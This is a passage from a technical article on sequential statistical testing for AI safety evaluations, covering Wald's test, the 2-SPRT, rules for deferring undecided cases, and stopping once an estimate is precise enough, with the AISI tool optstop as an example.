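| 1% | 97.1% | 113 |
| 2% | 74% | 156 |
| 2.5% | 54% | 158 |
| 3% | 36% | 145 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 79 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 30 |

Wald's formula is off by 5% when the true rate is 1%, and by almost 20% when the true rate is 5%, where most runs end with a jump over the upper boundary. An evaluator who uses the formula to budget should add a margin.

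Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test, sequential or not, with error probabilities no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many trials on average at both reference rates, *p*₀ and *p*₁. This is unusual, since one might expect a trade-off between clearing good models quickly and flagging bad ones quickly.

The theorem has three practical limitations. It assumes independent trials with a constant failure rate. It covers only the average number of trials, so another test may finish sooner in a particular run. It also compares tests by their actual error rates, which overshoot can push well below the rates the plan permits. The test in the running example is the fastest on average for error rates of 4.99% and 2.9%, but the plan permits 5% for each, so a faster test may also satisfy the plan.

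The evaluator can use the unused part of the false alarm limit to shorten the test. If the evaluator lowers the boundary for flagging from 2.944 to 2.47 and leaves the other in place, two failures within 20 trials or three within 60 flag the model. Both error rates are then 4.9%, still within the plan. The average length falls from 79 trials to 66 for a 5% model, and from 113 to 108 for a 1% model. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) provides code for this kind of exact calculation. For a test of 5% against 15% with both errors at 5%, it gives boundaries of 2.59 and −2.90, so there too the boundary for flagging moves much more than the one for clearing. The evaluator has to make these adjustments before testing begins.

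### Comparison with a fixed number of trials

The 181-trial test, which allows four failures, has an exact false clearance rate of 4.9% and an exact false alarm rate of 3.6%. With 180 trials, the false clearance rate would be 5.07%.

With its original boundaries, Wald's test uses 38% fewer trials on average than the fixed-size test for a 1% model, close to the saving of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report. For a 5% model it uses 57% fewer. An evaluator can get part of that 57% saving without Wald's method by stopping the fixed-size test at the fifth failure, after which the verdict can't change. The fixed-size test then averages 99 trials for a 5% model, compared with 79 for Wald's test. Stopping at the fifth failure saves almost no trials for good models, because they seldom fail five times, so most of the advantage of Wald's test comes from passing good models early.

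*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to AI agents that pass or fail a task and gives a similar example. It compares a pass rate of 90% with one of 80%, allowing a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a worse one. It reports 109 trials for the fixed-size test and, for the sequential test, about 52 for the good agent and 34 for the worse one. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's approximation gives about 54 trials in both cases. The saving for the worse agent would then be about half, not 69%.

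### Long runs in the indifference zone

Wald's test has no maximum length, and a single run can last far longer than the average. In the running example, a run exceeds the 181 trials of the fixed-size test 13% of the time for a 1% model, 32% for a 2.5% model, and 8% for a 5% model. For the 2.5% model, one run in a hundred exceeds about 590 trials.

Stricter error limits make the test longer. Novikov and colleagues calculated exact lengths for tests of a 5% rate against a 15% rate when the true rate is about 8% to 9%, where such tests are near their longest.

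| Limit on each error | Fixed-size test | Wald's test, average | Wald's test, exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 72 | 269 |
| 1% | 181 | 173 | 660 |
| 0.1% | 322 | 388 | 1,502 |

At the strictest limit, Wald's test takes more trials on average than the fixed-size test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the two reference rates. But an evaluator who sets very low error limits and then tests a borderline model may need more trials with a sequential test than with a fixed-size one, and can't tell in advance which models are borderline.

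The Kiefer–Weiss problem, which Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed in 1957, is to find the test with the smallest worst-case expected length for the same two error limits. The worst case is the failure rate at which the test takes longest on average. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) report in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, that nobody has found a strictly optimal test for the general problem. Computers can now solve particular cases numerically. For distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 15% one, with both error limits at 5%, Novikov and colleagues found a test that averages 65 trials in the worst case and never runs beyond 182.

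The boundaries of such a test change as trials accumulate. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) plots them for one pair of hypotheses, where they start further apart than Wald's and then move closer together. Stopping early therefore requires stronger evidence than stopping later.

### The 2-SPRT

Lorden proposed a simpler approximation in 1976, the 2-SPRT. It adds a third failure rate between the two reference rates and runs a one-sided test of each reference rate against it. One score measures the evidence for the middle rate over the acceptable rate, and the other measures the evidence for the middle rate over the unacceptable rate. Sampling stops when either score is high enough. The evaluator flags the model if the first score gets there first and clears it if the second does. Results from a borderline model are evidence against both reference rates, so the test can't run for long without reaching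 a boundary.

In the running example, the middle rate is 2.5%. The first score rises by 0.916 with each failure and falls by 0.0153 with each non-failure. The second falls by 0.693 with each failure and rises by 0.0260 with each non-failure. With a threshold of ln 20 = 2.996 for each score, each error rate is guaranteed to be at most 5%, and the test always ends by trial 365. But clearing a model with no failures takes 116 trials instead of 72, and a model can't be flagged before its fourth failure.

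Those thresholds are stricter than necessary, because each is set without accounting for the chance that the other score reaches its threshold first. Stepanov and Novikov simulated the test with the guaranteed thresholds and with lower ones that give the same error rates as Wald's test. They used normally distributed measurements rather than failures and non-failures, with means of 0 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Each result comes from 20,000 runs.

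| Test | Average length at either reference mean | Average length halfway between | Longest run halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | About 24 | 42.4 | 384 |
| 2-SPRT, guaranteed thresholds | About 33 | 48.2 | 93 |
| 2-SPRT, matched thresholds | About 27 | 37.1 | 77 |

With matched thresholds, the 2-SPRT needs five fewer observations on average midway between the reference means and about three more at each of them. Its clearest advantage is that the longest run falls from 384 observations to 77. The guaranteed thresholds don't reduce the average length, so an evaluator who wants that saving has to calibrate the thresholds first. The exact figures apply only to this setting, because normally distributed measurements don't produce the large jumps that rare failures do.

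Stepanov and Novikov also computed an optimal plan for pass-or-fail data, testing 30% against 50% with both error rates at 5%. Its largest expected length was 45.2 trials, compared with 50.8 for Wald's test with calibrated boundaries and 56.9 with the usual approximate ones. Calibrating the boundaries of Wald's test therefore achieved about half of the possible reduction in this example. They found no existing software for the 2-SPRT and wrote their own. The lack of software may help explain why evaluators seldom use the test.

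The value of these savings is debatable. Novikov and colleagues observe that at the failure rate where the test takes longest, the two verdicts are almost equally likely, so reaching one sooner is of limited practical use. They consider the test's behaviour at the two reference rates more important. For safety evaluation, this seems right about the average length. The upper limit on length is more valuable, because an evaluator has to book computing time and reviewers in advance. Capping Wald's test and deferring the unsettled cases also provides such a limit.

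### Savings measured on real models

The figures so far come from calculation and simulation. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, measured savings on stored results from real models. They used six datasets, about 14,400 examples in all, from the Open VLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 206 models that handle both images and text. A small language model scored the stored answers. Their program then read a first batch of 600 scores, followed by batches of 100, and stopped when the results met a chosen rule.

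They used group sequential testing with Pocock's thresholds rather than Wald's test. This method suits large batches and doesn't require two reference rates, but it assumes that examples are independent and that the average score roughly follows a normal distribution. The normality assumption works better for a benchmark score of 60 out of 100 than for a failure rate near 1%.

The experiment closest to a safety verdict combined two rules. The program dropped any model that scored clearly below 60 points, and stopped testing the others once it had estimated their scores to within 2 points. It dropped 86 of the 206 models and used 30% of the available examples overall, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule.

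Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the program usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, as about a quarter of the pairs did, it typically used all the data without reaching a conclusion. Treating differences of up to 2 points as ties let many of those comparisons stop early. Wald's test likewise finishes quickly in clear cases and uses most of its samples on close ones.

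The paper's most prominent figure is an 80% saving when estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points. Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise answer. The full benchmark gives a margin of about 1.4 points, and a smaller fixed sample would be enough for a margin of 2.5. The sequential method helps because the evaluator doesn't need to know the right sample size beforehand, but comparing it with the full benchmark overstates how much it helps.

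A second comparison has a similar weakness. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, while the sequential method separated 76%. But the sequential method could use the whole benchmark, which has twelve times as many examples, so the budgets weren't equal. The difference does show the risk of guessing a small sample size. None of these savings carries over directly to a test for rare failures, where the calculated 38% saving for a good model is more realistic.

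## Adding a rule for when to defer

Wald's test can't stop without a verdict, and on a borderline model it may run for hundreds of trials. An evaluator who wants to stop earlier has to add a rule that ends sampling and defers the case. The rule can depend on the number of trials, what the results show about the failure rate, the chance of still reaching a verdict, or how bad each outcome would be.

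Adding a deferral rule to the test can't raise the probability of either clearing a bad model or flagging a good one. If two evaluators apply the same test to the same results and only one can defer, they act identically until that one defers. So whenever the evaluator who can defer reaches a verdict, the other reaches the same verdict at the same trial. Deferral only removes some of the verdicts the test would otherwise have reached. This holds even if the rule is crude or depends on a reviewer's hunch, but it stops holding if someone later uses the same results to turn a deferred case into a verdict.

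### A cap on the number of trials

The simplest rule is to defer if the score is still between the boundaries after *N* trials. Take a cap of 112 in the running example. Only two kinds of run can clear a model by then: no failure in the first 72 trials, or exactly one failure in the first 72 and none in the next 40. Writing *q* for 1 − *p*, the chance of clearing is

*q*⁷² + 72 × *p* × *q*¹¹¹,

where 72 is the number of places the single failure can fall. For a 1% model this is 48.5% + 23.6% = 72.1%. Counting the runs that end in a flag in the same way gives the rest of the table.

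| True failure rate | Cleared | Flagged | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.1% | 2.2% | 25.7% |
| 2.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 49.0% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 74.0% | 22.3% |

Both errors are below those of the uncapped test (4.99% and 2.9%). In exchange, a quarter of the good models go to review.

Forcing a verdict at the cap raises the error rates. A run that is still open at trial 112 has two, three or four failures. If the evaluator clears all of these models, the false clearance rate rises from 3.7% to 26.0%. If the evaluator flags them all, the false alarm rate rises from 2.2% to 27.9%. If the evaluator goes by the sign of the score, clearing models with two failures and flagging those with three or four, the false clearance rate is 8.5% and the false alarm rate is 10.0%, which both exceed the plan's limits.

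Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, describe a version of Wald's test that the software company Atlassian uses to try out product changes. When a test reaches its maximum length undecided, they accept the hypothesis that the change has no effect. They correctly note that cutting an ideal test short reduces power (the chance of detecting a real effect) but doesn't raise the rate of false positives. This default is reasonable for them because the worst result is that a useful feature doesn't launch. A safety evaluator who copied it, with "the rate is acceptable" in place of "no effect", would clear every model whose test ended undecided, and would get the 26.0%.

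Their advice on choosing the cap carries over better. If the data are unreliable, they set the cap by the calendar, for example at 28 days to cover four weekly cycles. Otherwise they start from the size of a fixed test and simulate longer and longer caps until the sequential test has about the same power as the fixed one. In the running example, the exact cap matters a good deal because the test can clear a model only at trials 72, 112, 152 and so on. With a cap of 111, the test clears 48.5% of the 1% models. A cap of 112 raises this to 72%, and a cap of 152 raises it to 84%. With a cap of 181, the size of the fixed test, the evaluator would defer only the 13% of 1% models that take longer.

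A cap is easy to explain and limits how many samples a test can use. Some published rules would be hard to use without one. The rule in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to a prompt until a confidence bound places the share of bad answers below or above a limit. It has no third outcome, so sampling can continue almost indefinitely when the share is close to the limit. Even for a prompt that never produces a bad answer, the rule needs 1,222 samples to place the share below a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

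A cap treats all unsettled runs alike, even though a model with four failures at trial 112 is much more worrying than one with two. Some runs also lose any realistic chance of a verdict long before they reach the cap.

### An established middle

An evaluator can also defer because the results show that the failure rate is between the two limits. Soon after Wald introduced his test, Sobel and Wald (1949) adapted it to choose among three hypotheses about an average instead of two. They ran two of Wald's tests side by side, one for each dividing line between hypotheses, and stopped when both had finished. Armitage (1950) extended the approach to more hypotheses by testing them in pairs.

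In a safety evaluation, one test can rule out rates of 1% or less and the other can rule out rates of 5% or more. If both do, the rate is between 1% and 5%, and the evaluator defers.

The running plan already allows the evaluator to clear a model once the results are strong enough evidence against a 5% failure rate, so adding a deferral option requires making it harder to clear a model. Following Sobel and Wald, the evaluator could give each limit its own small indifference zone by running two tests, one of 0.5% against 2% and one of 3.5% against 7%. The model is cleared if the first test accepts 0.5%, flagged if the second accepts 7%, and deferred if they accept 2% and 3.5% respectively. With 5% error limits in each test, a model with no failures needs 194 trials to be cleared instead of 72.

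Showing that a rate is in the middle, between 1% and 5%, also takes many trials. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which studies when a language model's answers are reliable enough to act on, gives a lower bound on the average number of trials any sequential test needs to show that a rate is on the safe side of a limit. The bound is the total evidence required divided by the average evidence per trial. With both error rates at 5%, the total required is 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65. If the true rate is 2.5%, each trial gives an average of 0.0080 units of evidence against 5%, so the test needs at least 330 trials on average. It needs about as many to rule out 1%. The number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the limit. If the true rate is 4%, showing that it is below 5% takes at least 2,350 trials on average.

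This rule needs several times as many trials as a cap, and with a cap of 112 it would seldom take effect. It makes sense when a middling rate would lead to a different action from either verdict, such as a limited release with close monitoring. If both verdicts are acceptable in the indifference zone, there is little point in running 330 trials to show that neither would have been an error.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a modern form of the established middle. It tests whether an update raised a model's accuracy by more than a set tolerance, lowered it by more than that tolerance, or did neither. A judge model predicts the result for every prompt, and people then label prompts one at a time until there is enough evidence to decide.

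The method, SOLD, runs four one-sided tests at once. Each starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against its hypothesis at every label. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so the money is unlikely ever to grow much. "Improved" and "worsened" each require one test to succeed. "Negligible" requires two, one ruling out a real gain and one ruling out a real loss. Any wrong decision requires a test to reject one of two true hypotheses. SOLD therefore lets a test reject its hypothesis only after multiplying its money by 2/α, which is 40 for α = 5%, instead of the usual 20. This keeps the total chance of a wrong decision within α, no matter when labelling stops.

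If the developer stops early, the result is "no decision", which is separate from "negligible". A safety plan also needs to distinguish between tests that have shown the rate to be in the middle and a run that hit its cap, where the rate could still be anything.

Much of the paper is about which prompts people should label. The usual method, Neyman allocation, seldom picks prompts on which the judge is confident, which can be a mistake. When a label contradicts the judge, the method divides the correction by the chance of picking that prompt, so the correction is huge if the prompt is rarely picked. The bets have to stay small enough to withstand such a correction even if none ever comes. In the paper's example, the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a certain prompt correctly. Neyman allocation picks this prompt about a sixth as often as an uncertain one, yet the prompt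 restricts the bets about eleven times as much. SOLD picks such prompts more often. In simulations and on two question-answering datasets, it needed fewer labels in total than every method that Zhou and colleagues compared it with, while Neyman allocation needed more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. These tests measured differences in accuracy, which are usually much less lopsided than a failure rate near 1%, so the savings may not carry over to safety tests.

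### Deferring when a verdict is out of reach

An evaluator who has set a cap can often tell early that the test will probably end without a verdict. With a cap of 112 trials, a second failure rules out clearance, because a model with two failures needs 152 trials to be cleared. From then on, the test can only flag the model or leave it undecided. Suppose the count is still two at trial 89. A flag would then require three more failures in the last 23 trials. A model with a 5% failure rate produces that many 10.5% of the time, and a model with a 1% failure rate does so 0.15% of the time, so the evaluator may as well defer at trial 89 and save the remaining 23 trials.

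After each trial, the evaluator calculates the chance of reaching a boundary before the cap, and defers if that chance falls below a threshold set in advance, such as 20%. Statisticians call this stopping for futility. The chance depends on the true failure rate, which is unknown, so the plan must specify which rate to assume. Calculating the chance at both reference rates and using the higher result is a cautious choice.

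The rule gives up very few flags on really bad models. A model with a 10% failure rate that reached trial 89 with two failures would go on to produce the three failures 41% of the time, but it has only a 0.4% chance of reaching that point. The saving is also modest in this example, but it becomes more valuable with larger budgets or when each trial is a long and expensive agent episode.

The word "futility" can mislead, because in commercial experiments it often means reaching a conclusion of no effect rather than stopping without a conclusion. More than 75% of the decisions in Ho and Thomas's data came at what they call the futility boundary. This is Wald's lower boundary, where the experimenter accepts that the change has no effect. In a safety test, the corresponding boundary is the one for clearing the model. An evaluator who reads that most tests "stopped for futility" should check whether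 they reached a conclusion.

Before giving up, it also helps to know what is blocking the verdict. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system in which several models discuss a question and then either answer it or defer. It answers only if a cautious estimate of its reliability exceeds a threshold. The cautious estimate is the observed reliability minus two penalties, one of which shrinks as the number of calibration examples grows. These are the median values on two sets of questions:

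| Question set | Observed reliability | Penalties | Cautious estimate | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.97 | 0.03 + 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.88 | Answers |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.81 | 0.08 + 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.81 | Defers |

The paper attributes the deferrals on GPQA to too little calibration evidence, but that seems to be only part of the cause. The observed reliability is 0.81 before any penalty, which is no higher than the threshold, so more examples alone probably wouldn't lift the typical question above it. A safety evaluator can make the same check. A larger trial budget may be enough to reach a verdict if the run is short and the observed failure rate is well below 5%, but if the observed rate is 4%, it will mostly add trials without producing a verdict.

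### Weighing the costs

The rules so far don't consider how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that a false clearance costs 100 units, a false alarm 10 and a deferral 4, and let *u* be the probability that the model is unsafe, given the results. The expected cost of clearing the model is 100*u*, the expected cost of flagging it is 10(1 − *u*), and deferral costs 4 in any case. Deferral is therefore the cheapest action when

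100*u* > 4 and 10(1 − *u*) > 4,

which means when *u* is between 4% and 60%. Below 4% the evaluator should clear the model, and above 60% flag it. The range is so lopsided because a false clearance costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

Without deferral, the evaluator would switch from clearing to flagging at *u* = 1/11, or 9.1%, where both have an expected loss of 9.1 units. If the expected loss from deferring is higher than that, it is never the lowest of the three.

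This calculation is an ordinary application of decision theory. Akofor (2026), in *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection*, states the general form, in which the decision-maker multiplies each loss by the probability of incurring it and picks the action with the smallest total. But in Akofor's sequential tests, the third action is to continue sampling, which the calculation above leaves out. With even odds before the first trial, the evaluator would defer at once, because 50% is between 4% and 60%. A complete rule also has to weigh the resources another trial would use against what it might reveal. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* does this for AI agents, comparing at every step the value of deferring now with the value of one more observation. A simpler option is to use the calculation only at the cap, where continuing is no longer possible.

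The probability *u* comes from the score and the odds before testing. This table shows the three kinds of run still open at trial 112, assuming every model has a failure rate of either 1% or 5%.

| Failures in 112 trials | *u* if half of all models are unsafe | Cheapest action | *u* if one model in ten is unsafe | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | Defer | 2.9% | Clear |
| 3 | 58% | Defer | 13% | Defer |
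| 4 | 88% | Flag | 45% | Defer |

With even odds, the calculation improves on the plain cap. Flagging the models with four failures cuts deferrals of 5% models from 22% to 14% and raises the false alarm rate only from 2.2% to 3.4%, which is still within the plan. With the more optimistic odds, an evaluator who followed the calculation would clear models that failed twice, and the false clearance rate would be 8.5%. An evaluator who has promised to keep false clearances within 5% should therefore use the calculation only to choose among the actions that limit permits.

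It is easy to set the loss from deferring too low, because reviewers also make mistakes. If they clear one in ten unsafe models, the expected loss from deferring is 4 + 10*u*, where *u* is the probability that the model is unsafe, and deferral is best only when *u* is between 4.4% and 30%. A model with three failures in 112 trials should then be flagged when the odds are even.

Berger, Brown and Wolpert (1994) arrived at a "no-decision region" in a different way. An error limit set before the test gives the same figure for every cleared model, whether the evidence was overwhelming or barely sufficient. They wanted the error reported with a verdict to reflect the evidence obtained and to be acceptable to both frequentists and Bayesians. For two simple hypotheses, their test reports an error of 1/(1 + *R*), where *R* is the likelihood ratio in favour of the chosen hypothesis. If the hypotheses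 were equally likely beforehand, this is also the probability that the verdict is wrong. For example, a model that fails on trials 30, 41 and 47 is flagged with *R* = 20.4 and a reported error of 4.7%.

For some weak results, the two schools' figures can't be made to agree, so the test returns no decision. This no-decision region depends only on the hypotheses and the sampling plan. It doesn't account for budgets or losses, so it can't replace the other deferral rules, but the formula is useful when testing reaches its cap. For example, flagging a model after three failures in 112 trials would mean reporting a 42% chance of being wrong, which is a good reason to defer.

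### AgentAssay and other three-way tests

*AgentAssay* is the most developed attempt so far to build an inconclusive result into routine testing of AI agents. For each test scenario, the developer sets a required pass rate. The program runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% interval around the observed rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200. An inconclusive result sends the release to manual review unless another scenario has failed, in which case the program blocks the release.

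However, the interval is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand. A developer who runs 50 trials, then 100, then 200, and stops at the first conclusive result faces the problem of repeated looks again. The procedure for approving releases has a related fault. It collects trials with Wald's test, whose stopping point depends on the results, and then calculates an ordinary p-value as if the sample size had been fixed.

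The report draws on 7,605 trials of five models, and its main result is that Wald's test cut the number of trials by 78%, from 100 to 22. That reduction is largely a result of choosing 100 trials for the baseline. Every agent in the comparison passed every trial, and the sequential test took 22 trials each time, as one would expect if it always stopped at the first opportunity. A fixed test of 22 trials would also have met the report's 10% limit on passing a worse agent, because an agent that passes 90% of the time has a 0.9²², or 9.8%, chance of getting through 22 trials without a failure.

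Neither test detected any change in the agents, because the pass rate did not change. *AgentAssay* reports that a separate method, which compares patterns such as tool use and output length, detected 86% of behavioural changes. Experiments with deliberately planted faults were still in preparation, so it is hard to tell how many of these detections were false alarms. The text also gives 79% and 80% for results that the table lists as 86%. This is a single-author technical report, and someone else should check its proofs and baseline before anyone relies on the numbers. Its three-way design for releases is sensible regardless of the numbers.

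*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on more efficient evaluation of language models. It describes a small group of methods that can accept, reject, escalate or abstain, for example to send difficult cases to a better judge or to decide whether to promote a model. Nobody seems to have published a "continue, defer or stop" rule for testing whether a model is safe.

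### What has to follow a deferral

A deferral leaves the decision open, so the plan has to specify who takes the case, by when, and what happens to the model in the meantime. For a safety test, the model should stay unreleased. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) uses a similar rule for a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions: when the model can't decide, the action goes to a person or is denied. *AgentAssay* is less strict. It sends an inconclusive result to the release software as a special code, which a team can set to produce a warning instead of stopping the release. A busy team may ignore that warning and release the model as if it had passed.

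Treating deferrals as passes undoes the error limit. In the running example with a cap of 112, it raises the false clearance rate from 3.7% to 26%. Human review can have nearly the same effect if the reviewers are lenient. About 22% of the 5% models reach them, and the plan allows only another 1.3 percentage points of false clearances. The reviewers can therefore clear at most about 6% of the bad models they see. To stay within that limit, they need information that the test didn't have. They might read the answers marked as failures, check the judge's labels, or order a new test with error limits that account for the first one.

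The right next step depends on why the test stopped, so the record should give the reason. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), on how AI agents recover from failures, puts a release on hold for one of four reasons: incomplete records, records that can't be linked to one another, a behaviour that can't be observed, or ambiguous results. A repeat run is allowed only if the results are ambiguous and there is budget left. More trials wouldn't repair missing records. A safety evaluator might also list an interval that is still too wide, or an alarm that the failure rate has changed during the test.

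Developers may also be tempted to resubmit a deferred model until it passes. The approval system in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* guards against this by presenting the evidence in secret orders that stay the same for every request, so an identical request should get the same decision each time. If the orders changed with each request, someone could keep resubmitting until one of them led to approval.

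The opposite abuse is to defer nearly everything. A test that always defers has false clearance and false alarm rates of zero, but it is useless. A low cap on trials can cause this by accident. *AgentAssay* recommends at most 30 trials per scenario for routine software checks. In the running example, no model can be cleared before trial 72, so with a cap of 30 even a model that never fails would be deferred.

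This can also happen on purpose, if an evaluator lets clearances stand but turns every flag into a deferral. False clearances still make up no more than 5% of all tests, but every verdict a bad model receives is a clearance. This stays within the error limits because they cap wrong verdicts as a share of all tests, not as a share of verdicts.

A closed list of permitted reasons for deferring helps. *Bounded Loops* (2026) allows an automatic check on an AI agent's work to return "no opinion" only if somebody has called the check incorrectly or a reference file it needs is missing or unreadable. If the agent hands in an empty file, the check must reject it. Similarly, a safety evaluator shouldn't defer a decision on a model that has crossed the flagging boundary merely because the result is unwelcome. A genuine dispute over what counts as a failure can be on the list, provided that it is equally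 a reason to defer when a model is about to be cleared.

The plan should also limit how often the test defers, and the report should give the actual deferral rate next to the error rates. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) tests how often a system releases wrong results, and allows the answer "inconclusive" partly so that a system doesn't count as a success just because it releases very little. For the running example, a reasonable limit might be deferring at most 15% of 1% models. With the cap of 112, the test defers 26% of them, but a cap of 181 meets the limit. If reviewers can't handle that many deferrals, the evaluator has to run more trials or accept looser error limits.

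## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The stopping rules so far are all designed to reach a verdict. Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how often the model fails, to within a percentage point or two, and leaves the decision to someone else. They can sample until an interval around the estimated failure rate is narrower than a target width. This rule doesn't use *p*₀ or *p*₁.

### Precise estimates and settled verdicts

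An estimate can be precise before the test reaches a verdict. Suppose every 40th answer in the running example is a failure. After 1,000 trials the evaluator has seen 25 failures, and the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 1.6% to 3.7%. Wald's test still hasn't reached a verdict. Each failure cancels the 39 non-failures before it, so the score never drops below −1.61, and at trial 1,000 it is +0.02.

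The reverse also happens. A model that fails its first two trials has a score of 3.22, so the evaluator flags it, but the interval runs from 16% to 100%. If a model completes 72 trials without a failure, the evaluator clears it with an interval from 0% to 5.0%. The true rate could be one in 10,000 or one in 30. (These are ordinary intervals, calculated as if the number of trials had been fixed.)

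Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, gives a formula for the number of trials a precise estimate needs. For a 95% interval of width *w* it is about

4 × 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*² − 1.

The table applies it to an interval two percentage points wide.

| True failure rate | Trials for the interval | Average trials in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 113 |
| 2.5% | 940 | 158 |
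| 5% | 1,820 | 79 |
| 10% | 3,460 | 30 |

The formula probably gives too few trials at the lowest rates, where the interval is lopsided. The width rule needs the most trials for the models that Wald's test flags after very few, because the results vary more as the rate rises towards 50%. It is a poor choice for an evaluator who only needs a verdict, but makes more sense for comparing two versions of a model or forecasting how many harmful answers a model will give in use.

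### How optstop works

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, an open-source program that stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. It works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. Pilditch describes the method, which uses Bayesian credible intervals. The evaluator starts with a prior, a set of assumptions about which rates are plausible, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, a revised set of probabilities for those rates. A 97% credible interval contains 97% of the posterior probability.

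The evaluator divides the evaluation into groups, usually one for each combination of model and task. The program recalculates each prompt's interval after every repetition and stops repeating that prompt once the interval is narrow enough. At regular points, it also estimates the average rate for each group, using a statistical model that allows prompts to differ but pulls the rates of prompts with few answers towards the group average. Once the group's interval is narrow enough, the program skips the group's remaining trials.

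The default target is a 97% interval less than five percentage points wide. That limit is larger than the four-point gap between the 1% and 5% rates in the running example, so an evaluator who wants to tell those rates apart needs a stricter target.

Some intervals shrink too slowly to reach the target, so as a fallback the program fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops when the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper. If neither rule applies, the group runs to its full planned budget, according to *Optimal stopping*, AISI's introduction to the program.

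A group that stops on the fallback may still have a wide interval. When Pilditch tested it with deliberately loose settings, the fallback ended every run after about a fifth to a quarter of the trials, whether the target was five points or half a point. The program records which rule ended each group, and an evaluator should check that record before calling an estimate precise.

The program also has a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the fallback five times as strict. With the default target, the actual interval must then be less than one percentage point wide. For a single pool of trials in which the event never occurs, and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, this raises the number of trials needed from 68 to 348.

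Pilditch designed the safeguard for capability tests, where a rare success matters most. It doesn't apply to success rates near 100%. If a safety evaluator scores each refusal as a success, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 99% success rate, so the safeguard isn't triggered. It would apply to that model only if the evaluator scored the unsafe behaviour as the success.

### What the validation covers

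Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each pairing one of three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, or a continuous score) with low, medium or high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials (200 prompts with ten answers each). The program ran every trial but recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened run with the full one on the same data.

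Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. In the pass-or-fail settings, which are closest to a safety test, stopping early would have removed 59% to 84% of the trials.

A change of 0.006 is negligible for a benchmark score of 50%, but it is more than half of an acceptable failure rate of 1%. The nine settings also did not test the safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%.

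Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on synthetic data. In one case the simulated model succeeded in 0.65% of its trials. Without the safeguard, the program stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. With it, the program continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. An evaluator relying on the 2.7% estimate would have placed an acceptable model in the middle of the indifference zone.

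For this test, however, Pilditch had raised the safeguard's threshold from the default of 1% to 10%. The estimate at trial 120 was 2.7%, so with the default threshold the safeguard would probably not have applied, and the program would have stopped with the wrong estimate. An evaluator who expects failure rates of around 1% should consider a higher threshold.

The method requires the observations within a group to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, and the prompts to come in random order. If the easy prompts come first, stopping early gives a precise estimate of the rate on easy prompts rather than on the full set. Inspect can shuffle the prompts, but doesn't by default. Even with shuffled prompts, a model that changes during the test can break exchangeability.

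Narrow intervals can also contain the true value less often than their stated level. In simulations of the pass-or-fail method, 94% intervals contained the true average rate only about 80% of the time. The sample sizes were fixed, so early stopping wasn't the cause. Pilditch attributes the gap to limited samples and to the indirect way the method estimates the average.

The design of the simulations suggests a more specific explanation. The interval describes the average over the sampled prompts, but Pilditch checked it against the average over the whole population of prompts. Differences between prompts and randomness in the answers contributed equally to the error in the simulations. A 94% interval that accounts only for randomness in the answers would contain the population average about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found. Collecting more answers to the same prompts would narrow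 the interval without reducing the uncertainty about prompts the evaluator never drew.

### Asking for precision and a verdict

The evaluator still has to turn the estimate into a decision. One method uses a region of practical equivalence, a range of values close enough to a reference value that the difference doesn't matter. If the credible interval lies wholly inside the region, the evaluator accepts the reference value. If it lies wholly outside, the evaluator rejects it, and if it crosses an edge, the result is inconclusive. For example, in a safety test with a region from 0% to 5%, the evaluator would clear a model whose whole interval is below 5% and flag one whose whole interval is above it.

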